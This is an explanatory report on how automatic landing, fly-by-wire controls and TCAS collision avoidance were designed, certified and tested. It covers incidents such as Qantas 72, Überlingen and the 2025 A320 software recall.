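A fail-passive system has two channels that check each other. If they disagree, both disconnect without upsetting the flight path, and the pilots take over. The Boeing 737 used for the tests in *Autolanding a 737 Using GPS Integrity Beacons* (Cohen, Cobb and colleagues, 1995) had this arrangement, with two autopilots approved for Category IIIa. Both autopilots switched off at touchdown, so the system gave no guidance after landing.

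EASA's specifications for landing in poor visibility, CS-AWO, set limits for both kinds of system. They allow a fail-passive system to lose automatic control below the decision height up to once in 1,000 approaches (EASA, 2022). To keep fatal accidents to one in ten million landings, pilots would then have to deal safely with all but one in 10,000 of those losses. EASA requires that pilots be able to go around (abandon the landing and climb away) from any point down to touchdown without exceptional skill. It expects about ten flight tests of this, with simulator tests where necessary. Ten flights can show that the manoeuvre is practicable, but not that pilots would fail as rarely as one time in 10,000.

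A fail-operational system can lose one channel and still land the aircraft. The Smiths system for the Hawker Siddeley Trident, which British European Airways (BEA) flew on short routes, had three channels. If one channel's output differed from the other two, the system disconnected it and the remaining pair completed the landing. Comparing two channels can reveal a further fault but not which channel is wrong, so after one failure the system becomes fail-passive. CS-AWO requires fail-operational systems to behave this way. It also requires the total loss of the system below the alert height to be "extremely remote", a term that EASA's rules for large aircraft equate with about one in ten million flight hours.

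The alert height, often 100 or 200 feet above the runway, is the height below which the crew no longer reacts to the loss of a single channel. If a channel fails above it, they abandon the approach or continue to a higher decision height. If one fails below it, they let the system land, because it can still do so after one failure and there are only a few seconds left in which another could occur. The alert height concerns the condition of the equipment, unlike a decision height, which concerns what the pilots can see. Some Category III approaches have only an alert height.

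For the VC10, Elliott Brothers chose a third design, the duplicate-monitored system. It had two autopilots, each with its own comparison channel to detect faults. One autopilot flew the aircraft while the other followed its movements, ready to take over. Elliott expected this to be lighter and cheaper than three channels, but according to Lumsden the difference turned out to be small. The second autopilot was often slightly out of step with the first, so the aircraft jerked when the second took over, and the jerk made it disconnect as well. The failure of one autopilot could therefore disable its backup, even though the two had separate power supplies and wiring.

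France approved the Sud Aviation Caravelle for Category IIIa with only a single-channel autopilot, according to a contributor to *The first autoland in commercial service?*, a thread on a pilots' forum. The contributor credits the aircraft's gentle behaviour in the flare and its wings, which were large for its weight. Both would presumably have made a sudden disconnection easier to handle. Britain's official researchers later had second thoughts about the international requirement for fail-operational systems. Brown and Gurney, in *Manual landings in Category 3 conditions*, noted that the requirement was nearly a decade old, and that engineers had since learned a great deal about fog, avionics and runway lighting.

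### Proving that the system works

A manufacturer first has to show that aircraft touch down in the right place. The FAA's *AC 20-57A* (January 1971) called for touchdown points to fall within a 1,500-foot stretch of runway on a "two-sigma" basis, or in about 95% of landings. FAA criteria from this period also called for the aircraft's centre line to be within 27 feet of the runway's, on the same basis.

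A system can meet a 95% limit and still fail far more often than once in ten million landings. Suppose an aircraft with outer wheels 15 feet from its centre line lands on a runway 150 feet wide. A system that only just met the 27-foot limit would put a wheel over the edge about once in 110,000 landings if its errors followed a bell curve. Nobody can assume they do, because rare large errors may have causes, such as a gust or a distorted beam, that seldom appear in a test programme.

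The FAA therefore allowed manufacturers to calculate the scatter over a wide range of conditions, using a standard model of the wind, and to verify the calculation with test landings. In 1968 and 1969, for example, the VC10's engineers measured in the hangar how the actual aircraft and autopilot responded to signals, built a simulation from the results and compared it with flight records. The match was not good enough until they improved their models of turbulence and of noise in the radio beam. Once the simulation was accurate, the test flights only had to confirm its predictions.

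CS-AWO separately requires manufacturers to examine failures of the landing system, of other equipment such as engines and nose-wheel steering, and of the ground transmitters. They can do most of this in a simulator, but they have to check some cases in flight. They also have to measure how close the monitored signals come to their warning limits in normal use, because if the limits are too tight, the system will keep disconnecting unnecessarily.

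In the 737 tests of October 1994, Cohen and colleagues made 110 successful automatic landings using a satellite navigation system in place of ILS. The ILS standard for Category III allows at most one undetected guidance failure in two billion approaches, which is too rare to measure in flight tests, so they based their claim of comparable integrity on analysis and simulation. For the tests, they connected one experimental receiver to both of the 737's autopilots, which normally receive independent inputs. They judged their own software the part most likely to fail and saw no point in running a second copy of it, so they added separate output boards and timers that would disconnect the autopilot if the program froze.

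### Approval in steps

BEA ordered the three-channel Smiths system for the Trident in 1959 but started with a two-channel version. *Ear-to-ground* (1965), a trade journal column, reported that the Air Registration Board approved this version on 3 June 1965 and that eighty passengers landed with it at Heathrow a week later, which the column called the first such landing on a scheduled flight. The system was an "autoflare", which controlled the aircraft's pitch while the pilot steered left and right. The landing took place in fair weather. That November the aviation minister, Roy Jenkins, told Parliament that completely automatic landing needed more research before it could be certified for civil use (Hansard, 1965).

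Several airlines can claim a first in automatic landing, depending on the definition. Pan American claimed that a Boeing 727 made the first landing in passenger service under full automatic control, including steering, in New York on 27 February 1967. The FAST Museum in Farnborough says a Trident made the first genuinely blind landing with passengers on 4 November 1966. That date is a little puzzling because, according to *Aircraft Engineering and Aerospace Technology*, the Trident did not receive even its Category II approval until 1968.

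France was first to reach Category III. The forum accounts are less reliable than official records, but they are consistent with each other. The French authority approved the Caravelle on 2 March 1967, and *Trident Autoland*, another thread, says the authority gave the airline Air Inter operational approval in November 1968. On 9 January 1969 an Air Inter Caravelle flying from Lyon to Paris made the first commercial landing in actual Category IIIa weather. If those dates are right, the airline was allowed to use the aircraft this way about twenty months after the aircraft itself was approved.

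*The Advance Towards Category Three Automatic Landings* (1971) records that in February 1971 BEA's Tridents could still land automatically only in Category II conditions. BEA was using flight data recorders to collect the evidence for Category III. Douglas had likewise planned to use the DC-9's Category II flights to gather reliability figures and let pilots get used to the equipment. The Trident gained Category III approval during the 1970s, and Ferrier dates the final stage to 1979.

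The airline BOAC took the same approach with its VC10s and failed. It asked pilots to practise automatic landings in good weather, to build their confidence and to gather evidence for the Board of Trade, which granted operational approval. Regulators certificated the aircraft for Category II in 1969. The autopilot was very accurate, with errors at 150 feet that engineers measured in inches. But the system kept disconnecting unnecessarily, and it took too long to find out whether each modification had helped. Unlike BEA, BOAC flew mainly to places with little fog and seldom needed the system. In 1973 its successor, British Airways, decided to remove it.

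### When something disturbs the beam

Automatic landing also depends on keeping the ILS beams undisturbed, because aircraft and vehicles on the ground can reflect or block them. In poor visibility, air traffic controllers keep the areas around the transmitters clear and leave more space between flights. In better weather they don't, because these precautions reduce the number of flights an airport can handle. An automatic landing can therefore be riskier in moderate weather than in thick fog.

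A Singapore Airlines 777 had this problem at Munich on 3 November 2011, with 162 people on board. Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, put the visibility at two kilometres and the cloud base at 300 feet, which was good enough for Category I. The airline's manual recommended an automatic landing in such weather, and the captain chose one without telling the controllers, who let a smaller jet take off ahead of the 777. The smaller jet flew low in front of the localizer and bent the beam just as the 777 was about to land.

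All three of the 777's localizer receivers received the same wrong signal, so nothing on board indicated a fault. The monitors on the ground did not indicate one either, because the disturbance was too short. The aircraft banked left about 30 feet above the runway and touched down on its left wheels. According to the captain's account and sounds on the cockpit recording, he pressed the button for an automatic go-around at almost the same moment. It had no effect, because Boeing had designed the function to switch off once the wheels were on the ground.

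The autopilot, still engaged, steered towards the false centre line. About seven seconds after touchdown the 777 left the runway at 123 knots. The pilots pushed the rudder pedals hard enough to disconnect the autopilot, and the aircraft swung back, crossed the runway and stopped on the grass on the other side. Nobody was hurt and the aircraft was undamaged. The airline had warned its pilots about beam interference and told them to be ready to take over, but this crew had only a few seconds to recognise the interference and expected the go-around button to work.

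The BFU thought telling controllers about a planned automatic landing should become standard practice for crews worldwide. A case at Sydney on 10 September 2025 suggests this isn't enough. The crew of a Boeing 767 freighter told the controllers twice that they were going to practise an automatic landing, and two of the three pilots believed the transmitter area would therefore be clear. But two Airbus A380s taxied in front of the glideslope aerial and disturbed the signal, according to the ATSB's *Descent below glideslope involving Boeing 767, VH-XQU* (2026).

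The 767's autopilot lowered the nose, detected the interference and switched to a backup mode that held the aircraft in the descent it had just begun. The crew received a warning fifteen seconds after the nose dropped but left the autopilot engaged for another minute while they discussed changing to a different kind of approach. The aircraft levelled off about 1,000 feet below the correct path. Boeing was already planning a software update for 2027, which will limit how steeply the 767 can descend in this mode and disconnect the autopilot if the problem persists.

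### Radio altimeters and 5G

The radio altimeter also depends on its surroundings. It uses frequencies between 4.2 and 4.4 gigahertz, and in early 2021 American telephone companies bid about $81 billion for rights to 3.7 to 3.98 gigahertz, mostly for 5G. RTCA, the body that publishes DO-178C, had warned in October 2020 that 5G signals could cause harmful interference, because many altimeters also pick up transmissions outside their band. A wrong height reading near the ground could start the flare at the wrong moment. It could also affect other equipment. The FAA warned that on the Boeing 787 it might stop the reverse thrust and speed brakes from working properly after landing.

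The wireless industry pointed to the 220-megahertz gap between the two bands and to dozens of countries that already used similar frequencies without trouble. The FAA accepted that there were no proven cases of harmful interference abroad, but noted that some of those countries had lower power limits or restrictions near airports. In December 2021 it issued an airworthiness directive that banned automatic landings and some other operations wherever it judged that 5G signals might interfere. AT&T and Verizon postponed their launch twice, to 19 January 2022, and then held back transmitters near airports. The FAA checked altimeter models one by one and within about ten days had cleared about 90% of the US airline fleet for most low-visibility landings. From July 2023 it required airliners making such landings to have altimeters that could tolerate the signals.

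The lack of incidents abroad was evidence of safety, but weak evidence, because regulators want this kind of failure to happen less than once in ten million landings. But the FAA had not shown that a dangerous error was likely. The argument may well return, because in July 2025 Congress ordered an auction of at least another 100 megahertz between 3.98 and 4.2 gigahertz, next to the altimeters' band.

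### An automatic landing for emergencies

In 2019 the American avionics company Garmin introduced a system that automatically lands a small aircraft when its pilot can no longer fly. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, or it can start by itself. It chooses an airport, alerts air traffic control, flies there using satellite navigation, lands and stops the aircraft. The FAA first approved it in 2020, for three single-engine models, and King Air Magazine reports that more than 1,700 aircraft now have it. Garmin's system can be less reliable than an airliner's and still improve safety, because without it the passengers would probably crash.

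Garmin Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when it landed a twin-engined Beechcraft King Air at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* (Thurber, 2025) quotes a statement from Garmin confirming the activation and the successful landing. The aircraft had just left Aspen when it suddenly lost cabin pressure, according to McMillin's *Super King Air 200 Deploys Garmin Autoland During Depressurization*. ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system* (2025) reported that two pilots and no passengers were on board, and that the FAA said the pilot had lost contact with air traffic control.

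The pilots stayed conscious, put on oxygen masks and decided to leave the system engaged, according to heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*. They could presumably have taken over if it had gone wrong, so the system has yet to rescue an aircraft that nobody on board could fly.

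## Fly-by-wire flight controls

Regulators could approve automatic landing one category at a time because pilots could always land by hand or divert to an airport with better weather. Engineers couldn't introduce fly-by-wire in the same way, because it controls the aircraft from the first take-off, whether or not the autopilot is on. They made the change gradual by keeping an older or simpler control system as a backup and relying on it less as they gained experience.

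### What each stage kept as a backup

| Aircraft | Date | Electrical system | Backup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concorde | First flight 1969 | Two analogue channels | Full mechanical controls |
| NASA's F-8 | First digital flight 1972 | One digital computer | Three analogue channels |
| F-16 fighter | First flight 1974 | Four analogue channels | None |
| Airbus A320 | In service 1988 | Seven digital computers | Mechanical control of the rudder and the tailplane angle |
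| Boeing 777 | In service 1995 | Three digital computers, each with three lanes | A direct electrical path, plus cables to the tailplane and two spoilers |

NASA removed the rods and cables between the stick and the control surfaces of an F-8, a Navy fighter. On 25 May 1972 the test pilot Gary Krier flew it with a guidance computer from the Apollo Moon programme. If the computer failed, Krier could fall back on the analogue channels, but he had no mechanical backup. In 1976 NASA replaced the Apollo computer with three newer ones that checked each other, and kept an analogue backup.

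The F-16's designers made the aircraft slightly unstable so that it would turn faster. A pilot could not have controlled it for long without the electronics, so a mechanical backup would have been useless. If the electronics failed, the pilot could use the ejection seat.

Airbus was cautious and kept a mechanical backup on the A320. If every flight-control computer stops, the pilots can still raise or lower the nose with a wheel that adjusts the tailplane, and turn with the rudder pedals. Airbus meant the backup mainly to keep the aircraft in the air while the crew restarts the computers. It replaced the mechanical backup with a separate electrical one on the A380, which entered service in 2007.

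### From the stick to the control surface

When an A320 pilot moves the sidestick, sensors turn the movement into an electrical signal. A computer combines this signal with measurements of airspeed, attitude and angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) from three separate units. In normal flight, pulling the stick commands a load factor (the force on the aircraft in multiples of its weight, or g), and moving it sideways commands a rate of roll. After each command to a control surface, another sensor measures how far the surface has moved, and the cycle repeats many times a second.

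Airbus and Boeing chose different ways to catch a faulty computer. Each A320 flight control computer has two halves that calculate the command separately. If the results differ by too much for too long, the computer disconnects and another takes over. One of the two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs) normally moves the elevators, with the other in reserve. If both fail, two of the three spoiler and elevator computers can move the elevators instead. The remaining two computers control the rudder.

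The 777 relies more on voting. Its three flight computers exchange their commands and use the middle value, so one wildly wrong command has no effect, even before anyone knows which computer produced it.

Both manufacturers also worried that identical computers would contain identical mistakes. The A320 has two main kinds of computer, and Airbus had a different company build each, one using Motorola processors and the other Intel. The two halves of each computer also run different programs, so there are four programs across the two kinds. Engineers call such designs dissimilar.

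Boeing put processors from three manufacturers in each 777 flight computer and compiled the program separately for each one. It had also planned to have separate teams write separate programs. According to the Boeing engineer Y. C. Yeh, the teams needed so much contact with Boeing to clarify the requirements that their independence was in doubt, and the company went back to a single program. These differences therefore protect against faults in the chips and compilers, but not against a mistake in the program.

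### Limits on what the pilot can do

Airbus calls the rules that turn stick movements into control-surface movements "laws". Under normal law, an A320 pilot cannot bank beyond 67 degrees, or pitch the nose more than 30 degrees above the horizon or 15 degrees below it. With the flaps up, the computers keep the load factor between −1 and 2.5 g. They also prevent a stall by limiting the angle of attack, and raise the nose if the aircraft goes too fast. Engineers call these limits flight-envelope protection.

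The protections need reliable measurements. If too many sensors or computers fail, the aircraft drops to alternate law, in which the pilot still commands g but the computers no longer prevent a stall. Air France 447, an A330, was in alternate law when its crew stalled it in 2009. Direct law is the next level down, where the control surfaces follow the stick and the pilot trims by hand. The 777 has a similar sequence of normal, secondary and direct modes.

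Boeing also gave the 777 envelope protection, but its pilots can override it. Beyond 35 degrees of bank, for example, the control wheel pushes back, but a pilot who pushes harder can keep rolling. Boeing kept large control columns that move together, so each pilot can see and feel what the other is doing. Airbus sidesticks move separately, and the computers add the two pilots' inputs. Airbus' *A320 Family Digest of available enhancements* (2024) lists a light and a spoken warning for simultaneous inputs as optional upgrades.

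The case for hard limits is clearest when a crew suddenly finds a mountain ahead. An Airbus pilot can pull the stick fully back and let the computers hold the steepest safe climb, while a Boeing pilot has to find the edge of the stall by feel. Supporters of Boeing's approach often cite a China Airlines 747 that fell about 30,000 feet in 1985. Its crew recovered by pulling about 5 g, which bent the wings, and an Airbus would have limited them to half that. Airbus's defenders reply that the protections would have prevented the dive. Both arguments seem right, but they apply to different emergencies, and the protections become a hazard if they rely on wrong measurements.

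### Whether separately written programs fail independently

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether dissimilar programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that used radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on the same million test cases.

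Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others got more than 99% of the cases right. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently. On two of those cases, eight programs failed. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the failures were independent, with more than 99% confidence.

Several versions were still much more reliable than one. Averaged over every possible group of three, a majority vote would have failed about 37 times in a million, compared with about 700 for a single version. That is a 19-fold improvement, but if the versions had failed independently, the rate would have been about one in a million.

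Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had already explained in 1985 why this might happen. Some inputs are harder than others, and they are hard for every programmer. Suppose 1% of inputs are tricky and each program has a 10% chance of getting any given one wrong. Each program then fails on 0.1% of all inputs. If their failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one input in a million. They actually fail together on one in 10,000, because both fail only on the tricky inputs, even if their programmers made different mistakes.

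Algirdas Avižienis, who had pioneered the method at the University of California, Los Angeles, objected that the students' development process had not been rigorous enough. His group had six teams each write an automatic landing program in a different language, and found few shared faults. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had set out only to test the assumption that versions fail independently, and that the assumption had not held. Les Hatton argued in 1997 that several versions were still worthwhile because no known method would improve a single program as much.

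The experiment therefore supports Airbus's decision to use different programs, but it does not support multiplying their failure rates to estimate how often they would all fail together. It also did not cover mistakes in the specification, which every team shares.

### Failures that testing missed

On 1 August 2005 a Malaysia Airlines 777 was climbing through 38,000 feet after leaving Perth when it pitched up without any command from the crew. It climbed to about 41,000 feet and slowed to 158 knots, and the stall warning went off. The pilots disconnected the autopilot and returned to Perth, and nobody was hurt.

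Australian investigators traced the upset to the unit that measured the aircraft's motion. It had six accelerometers so that it could keep working if one failed. One failed in 2001, and the unit stayed in service. When a second failed during the flight, an error in the software that managed the accelerometers let the unit use the one that had failed in 2001, and false readings reached the flight computers despite the spares. Testing had not covered this sequence of failures. Within a month the FAA ordered airlines to go back to an earlier version of the software, and a corrected version followed.

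The fault behind Qantas flight 72 was in the specification. On 7 October 2008 the A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when one of its three air data units began sending brief, wildly wrong values for the angle of attack. The flight computers twice pushed the nose down, and the aircraft lost 650 feet the first time. At least 110 passengers and nine crew were injured, many of them by hitting the ceiling.

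The computers were supposed to ignore such spikes by using the last good value for 1.2 seconds after one appeared. But if a second spike arrived just as the 1.2 seconds ended, they treated it as valid data. All three computers followed this rule, so having three didn't help, and running different programs written to the same rule would not have helped either. Airbus first told crews how to switch off a faulty unit and then redesigned the rule. Investigators never found out why the unit had sent the spikes.

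They knew of only one such upset in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340. Taken at face value, that rate is within the limit for a hazardous failure but about 36 times the limit for a catastrophic one. A test programme of a few thousand hours would almost certainly have missed it.

Voting can also reject the one correct measurement. In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa A321 froze at nearly the same angle, and the computers disregarded the third. The computers lowered the nose to prevent a stall, although none was imminent, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew stopped the descent. The FAA warned that stall protection triggered this way could keep pushing the nose down. Regulators required software for the elevator and aileron computers that better detected blocked sensors. After more reports of multiple blocked sensors,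 the FAA proposed another upgrade in 2018.

### The A320 software recall of 2025

Airbus later wrote a new version of the ELAC software, L104, to reduce the risk of losing control. According to Airbus, L104 kept the envelope protections available after certain failures and limited how far pilots could raise the nose in alternate law.

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancun to Newark pitched down in smooth air at 35,000 feet. It lost only about 100 feet, but 22 of the 124 people on board suffered minor injuries, according to the American investigators' preliminary report, *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026). The French accident investigation bureau's notice, *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, says the movement lasted four to five seconds and probably happened as one elevator aileron computer (ELAC) took over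 from the other.

Airbus' *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), a notice to airlines dated 28 November, blamed a vulnerability to solar flares in one type of ELAC running L104. In the worst case, the elevators could move far enough to overload the aircraft's structure. Airlines had to return both ELACs to the previous version, L103+, before the next passenger flight. Airbus estimated that this would take three hours of labour per aircraft. Industry sources told CTV News (*Europe's Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight control incident*) that about two-thirds of the affected jets needed only a software change. By 1 December, fewer than 100 of about 6,000 aircraft still needed fixing (Airbus, 2025).

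The solar explanation is doubtful. Slashdot's *Was the Airbus A320 Recall Caused By Cosmic Rays?* quotes a Space.com report that solar radiation that day was unremarkable. But cosmic rays from outside the solar system arrive all the time, and a single particle can flip a bit in a computer's memory. If a cosmic ray was responsible, the aircraft were at risk every day, not only during solar storms.

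Redundancy normally protects against flipped bits, because a particle affects one channel, whose output then differs from the others'. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, suspects that L104's new functions were not cross-checked between channels and that the software didn't protect its critical data well enough. Daniels helped write DO-178C and worked on the A380's landing gear software, which kept three copies of critical values so it could repair a damaged one. His explanation is a guess, and the American investigation was still open when he wrote.

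EASA attributes the weakness to the L104 software update, which was meant to prevent loss of control but introduced a new way for it to happen. The aircraft type had been in service for 37 years. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), issued in July, keeps the ban on L104 but lets airlines install later versions that don't have the problem. Aircraft that went back to L103+ lost the protections L104 had added.

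### Accident rates by generation

Despite these failures, fly-by-wire aircraft have a very good record. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) compares accident rates by aircraft generation. The third generation has electronic displays and flight-management computers, and the fourth adds fly-by-wire with envelope protection. Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* names the technology introduced with each generation, along with continual smaller improvements, as a key reason the fatal accident rate has kept falling.

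Envelope protection should prevent loss of control in flight, so the figures for those accidents are the most relevant. Airbus' *Accident Rates* reports a fatal loss-of-control rate 91% lower for fourth-generation aircraft than for third-generation ones. It also reports that the fourth generation had made more than 293 million flights by the end of 2025, with no fatal accident of this kind in the last decade. The 91% drop is decent evidence that the protections work.

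It is harder to say how much of the difference fly-by-wire controls explain. In 2025, IATA members had 0.72 accidents of all kinds per million flights, compared with 3.09 for other airlines. If the safer airlines also fly more of the newer jets, their training and maintenance explain part of the gap. Newer aircraft also have better engines and warning systems. Airbus's third-generation category includes the 737 MAX, whose two crashes count as loss of control, although they were caused by MCAS, a new automated function, and not by the lack of fly-by-wire. Airbus also has a commercial interest in the comparison, because it has sold fly-by-wire airliners since 1988.

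Comparing the A320 with the Boeing 737 models of the late 1990s and 2000s removes some of these differences, because similar airlines fly both on similar routes. Those 737s have conventional controls, and in Boeing's tables their fatal accident rate has been close to that of the A320 family. Envelope protection has probably prevented some crashes, but a well-run airline can evidently be about as safe without it.

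## Collision avoidance, from TCAS to ACAS X

Unlike a fly-by-wire computer, which only has to control its own aircraft, a collision-avoidance system has to estimate where another aircraft is going, and it works only if the pilots follow its instructions. TCAS, the standard system since the early 1990s, applies rules that engineers wrote by hand and revised several times as problems turned up in service. Its successor, ACAS X, looks up its advice in a table that a computer calculated in advance.

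### Three collisions and a law

In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people. The accident led to the creation of the FAA two years later, according to *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012). The accident also started a search for a device that would protect aircraft when air traffic control failed.

Manufacturers had working devices by the early 1970s, but the FAA and the airlines concluded that they would raise too many false alarms near busy airports. Each device also detected only aircraft carrying the same equipment. In the mid-1970s, engineers got around this limitation by using the transponders that airliners already carried for ground radar.

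In 1978 an airliner and a light aircraft collided over San Diego, killing 144 people, and the FAA stepped up work on collision avoidance. It chose TCAS in 1981. After a similar collision killed 82 people at Cerritos, California, in 1986, Congress required the system on airliners with more than 30 seats.

TCAS went into service in stages, as automatic landing had. The FAA's introductory booklet on the system describes the trials. In 1982 Piedmont Airlines flew a prototype for about 900 hours on scheduled flights with the displays hidden from the pilots. In 1987 it flew an improved version for 1,200 hours, and this time the pilots could act on the advice. United and Northwest then flew near-production units for another 4,500 hours.

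These trials were far too short to include many real collision threats. They mainly showed how often the system would interrupt pilots, and even that evidence was not conclusive. Studies of radar data had suggested that 90% of manoeuvres would need less than 300 feet of climb or descent. Once whole fleets had TCAS, pilots often climbed or descended much further, which disrupted air traffic control. Version 7.0, whose standard dates from 1997, was designed to make alerts rarer and manoeuvres smaller.

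### How TCAS chooses a manoeuvre

TCAS measures danger mainly in time. It divides the distance to the other aircraft by the speed at which the two are closing, which gives the approximate time to their closest approach, called tau:

tau (seconds) = distance (nautical miles) ÷ closing speed (knots) × 3,600

Suppose two airliners at 35,000 feet are flying straight at each other at 450 knots each, a closing speed of 900 knots. When they are 12 nautical miles apart, tau is 48 seconds, and each crew gets a traffic advisory. A voice says "Traffic, traffic" and the other aircraft's symbol turns yellow on the display. At 8.75 miles, tau is 35 seconds, and each crew gets a resolution advisory, which tells them to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. TCAS makes a similar calculation for height, so it gives no alert if the aircraft will pass well above or below each other.

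Time alone is a poor measure of danger when one aircraft is slowly overtaking another. At a closing speed of 20 knots, tau is still more than three minutes when the aircraft are 1.1 miles apart. TCAS therefore also uses minimum distances, and at that height 1.1 miles is close enough for a resolution advisory whatever the closing speed.

The thresholds are shorter at low altitude, where aircraft normally fly closer together:

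| Height of the aircraft | Traffic advisory | Resolution advisory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 1,000 feet above ground | 20 seconds | None |
| 1,000 to 2,350 feet above ground | 25 seconds | 15 seconds |
| 5,000 to 10,000 feet | 40 seconds | 25 seconds |
| 20,000 to 42,000 feet | 48 seconds | 35 seconds |

To choose a manoeuvre, TCAS projects a climb and a descent. It assumes that the pilot reacts after five seconds and then accelerates vertically at a quarter of a g until the aircraft is climbing or descending at 1,500 feet per minute. It generally selects the direction that gives more separation, with a preference for not crossing the other aircraft's altitude. It then selects the gentlest instruction that still achieves a minimum vertical gap of 300 to 700 feet, depending on altitude.

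If both aircraft have TCAS, the first unit to select a direction sends the other a message ruling that direction out. When both select the same direction at the same moment, the unit whose transponder has the higher identification number reverses its choice.

### Measuring the benefit

Collisions between airliners are too rare to show directly how much TCAS helps. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) puts the current rate for jet transports at one per 650 million flight hours, nearly a hundred times lower than in 1970. The world's jets fly about 75 million hours a year, so that rate is based on roughly one collision in a decade. Radar and air traffic control also improved over the period, so the decline can't be attributed to TCAS alone.

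Researchers therefore simulate encounters. They collect radar tracks of aircraft that came close to each other, fit a statistical model to the speeds, angles and changes in altitude, and use it to generate large numbers of new encounters. One early model used 1,683 real encounters from 12 radar sites. Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008) describe a model that used 427,367 from 134 sites.

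Analysts run each simulated encounter with and without TCAS and count the near mid-air collisions, in which the aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. Fewer than one in ten of these would be an actual collision. The risk ratio is the probability of a near collision with the system divided by the probability without it, so a ratio of 0.1 means the system removes 90% of the risk.

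*The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) gives ratios from simulations at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which helped develop TCAS. Katz and colleagues cite an earlier analysis.

| Encounter | Risk ratio | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One aircraft has TCAS | About 0.13 | Katz and colleagues |
| Both have it and both crews respond | About 0.016 | Katz and colleagues |
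| Both have it and both crews respond, Europe | About 0.02 | Kuchar and Drumm |
| Both have it but one crew does not respond, Europe | 0.23 | Kuchar and Drumm |

The best figures depend on pilots responding properly, and often they don't. Kuchar and Drumm report on eight months of monitoring around Boston in 2005 and 2006. When TCAS told pilots to climb, only 13% of them responded as quickly and strongly as it was designed for. Another 63% moved in the right direction but too slowly or too gently, and 24% moved the wrong way. Some of the pilots who moved the wrong way had probably seen the other aircraft and judged it no danger. A risk ratio of 0.02 is therefore an estimate of what TCAS could achieve with ideal pilots, and the real benefit is smaller.

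TCAS can also cause a near collision, for instance if the other aircraft reports the wrong altitude. The FAA's safety study counted these cases and still found that TCAS reduced near collisions by more than 90%.

### Japan, Überlingen and version 7.1

On 31 January 2001 a Japanese controller told a Japan Airlines Boeing 747 to descend when he meant to instruct the airline's DC-10 nearby. TCAS told the 747's crew to climb and the DC-10's crew to descend. The 747's captain followed the controller's instruction, so both aircraft descended. They passed less than 200 metres apart with 677 people on board, and the 747's last-second dive injured about 100 of them.

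Seventeen months later the same conflict between a controller and TCAS ended in a collision. On the night of 1 July 2002 a Russian Tupolev 154 and a DHL Boeing 757 were cruising at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev to descend. Before he had finished speaking, TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend. The Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller and the 757's crew obeyed TCAS. The aircraft collided about 35 seconds later, and all 71 people on board died. Japan's investigators published their report on the 2001 incident eleven days after the collision.

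If TCAS had reversed its instructions, it would probably have saved both aircraft, because the Tupolev was already descending and the 757's crew was doing what TCAS told it. Version 7.0 could order a reversal, but only under strict conditions. Kuchar and Drumm explain why it didn't:

- Only the aircraft with the lower identification number could start a reversal, and that was the Tupolev.
- The Tupolev's TCAS assumed that its crew was following the instruction to climb. On that assumption the aircraft would miss each other, so it saw no need to reverse until the last few seconds.
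- Even if the 757 had been the one in charge, a further rule blocked reversals when the aircraft were within 100 feet of each other vertically, as these were throughout.

The 100-foot rule was meant to prevent a reversal just as two aircraft crossed in altitude. Its designers had not allowed for two aircraft descending side by side.

Researchers who searched European records found ten cases, including the Überlingen collision, in which one aircraft had flown against its advisory and TCAS had failed to reverse its advisories. EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic management in Europe, estimated that this happened there more than fifty times a year and would cause a collision about once every four years.

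Regulators changed the procedures first. In November 2003 ICAO made it explicit that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if a controller tells them to do something else. Controllers must also stop giving instructions to an aircraft once its crew reports that it is responding to an advisory. The Boston figures date from after this change, so a clear rule was evidently not enough to make pilots respond as TCAS assumes.

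The software took longer. Under the new reversal logic, TCAS checks whether the aircraft is moving as instructed, and it can reverse its instruction when the two aircraft are less than 100 feet apart. Lincoln Laboratory simulated encounters in which one crew disobeyed. In the cases where the new logic made a difference, it increased the separation 92% of the time, prevented a near collision 22% of the time, and caused one 2% of the time.

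Version 7.1 also replaced the announcement "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "Level off, level off". The old announcement meant that the pilot should climb or descend more slowly, but some pilots misunderstood it and climbed or descended faster.

RTCA published the standard for version 7.1 in June 2008, six years after the collision. The EU required it on new aircraft from March 2012 and on existing ones from December 2015. ICAO required it for new installations from January 2014 and for all aircraft that must carry the system from January 2017. In the United States, the FAA expected older versions to remain in use for the foreseeable future.

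### From rules to a table

By then the FAA was already supporting work on a replacement. TCAS had accumulated many rules and exceptions, and changing one could affect the collision risk or the number of alerts in ways that were hard to predict. It also raised too many alerts. In more than four years of American data, 51% of resolution advisories occurred when aircraft were safely passing 500 feet above or below each other in visual conditions.

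For ACAS X, Lincoln Laboratory's engineers specified what the system should avoid and had a computer work out the best advice for every situation. In the version for airliners, a situation (or state) consists of five things: the difference in height between the aircraft, the vertical speed of each, the time until they are dangerously close horizontally, and the last advice given. Covering the possibilities may take up to 10 million states.

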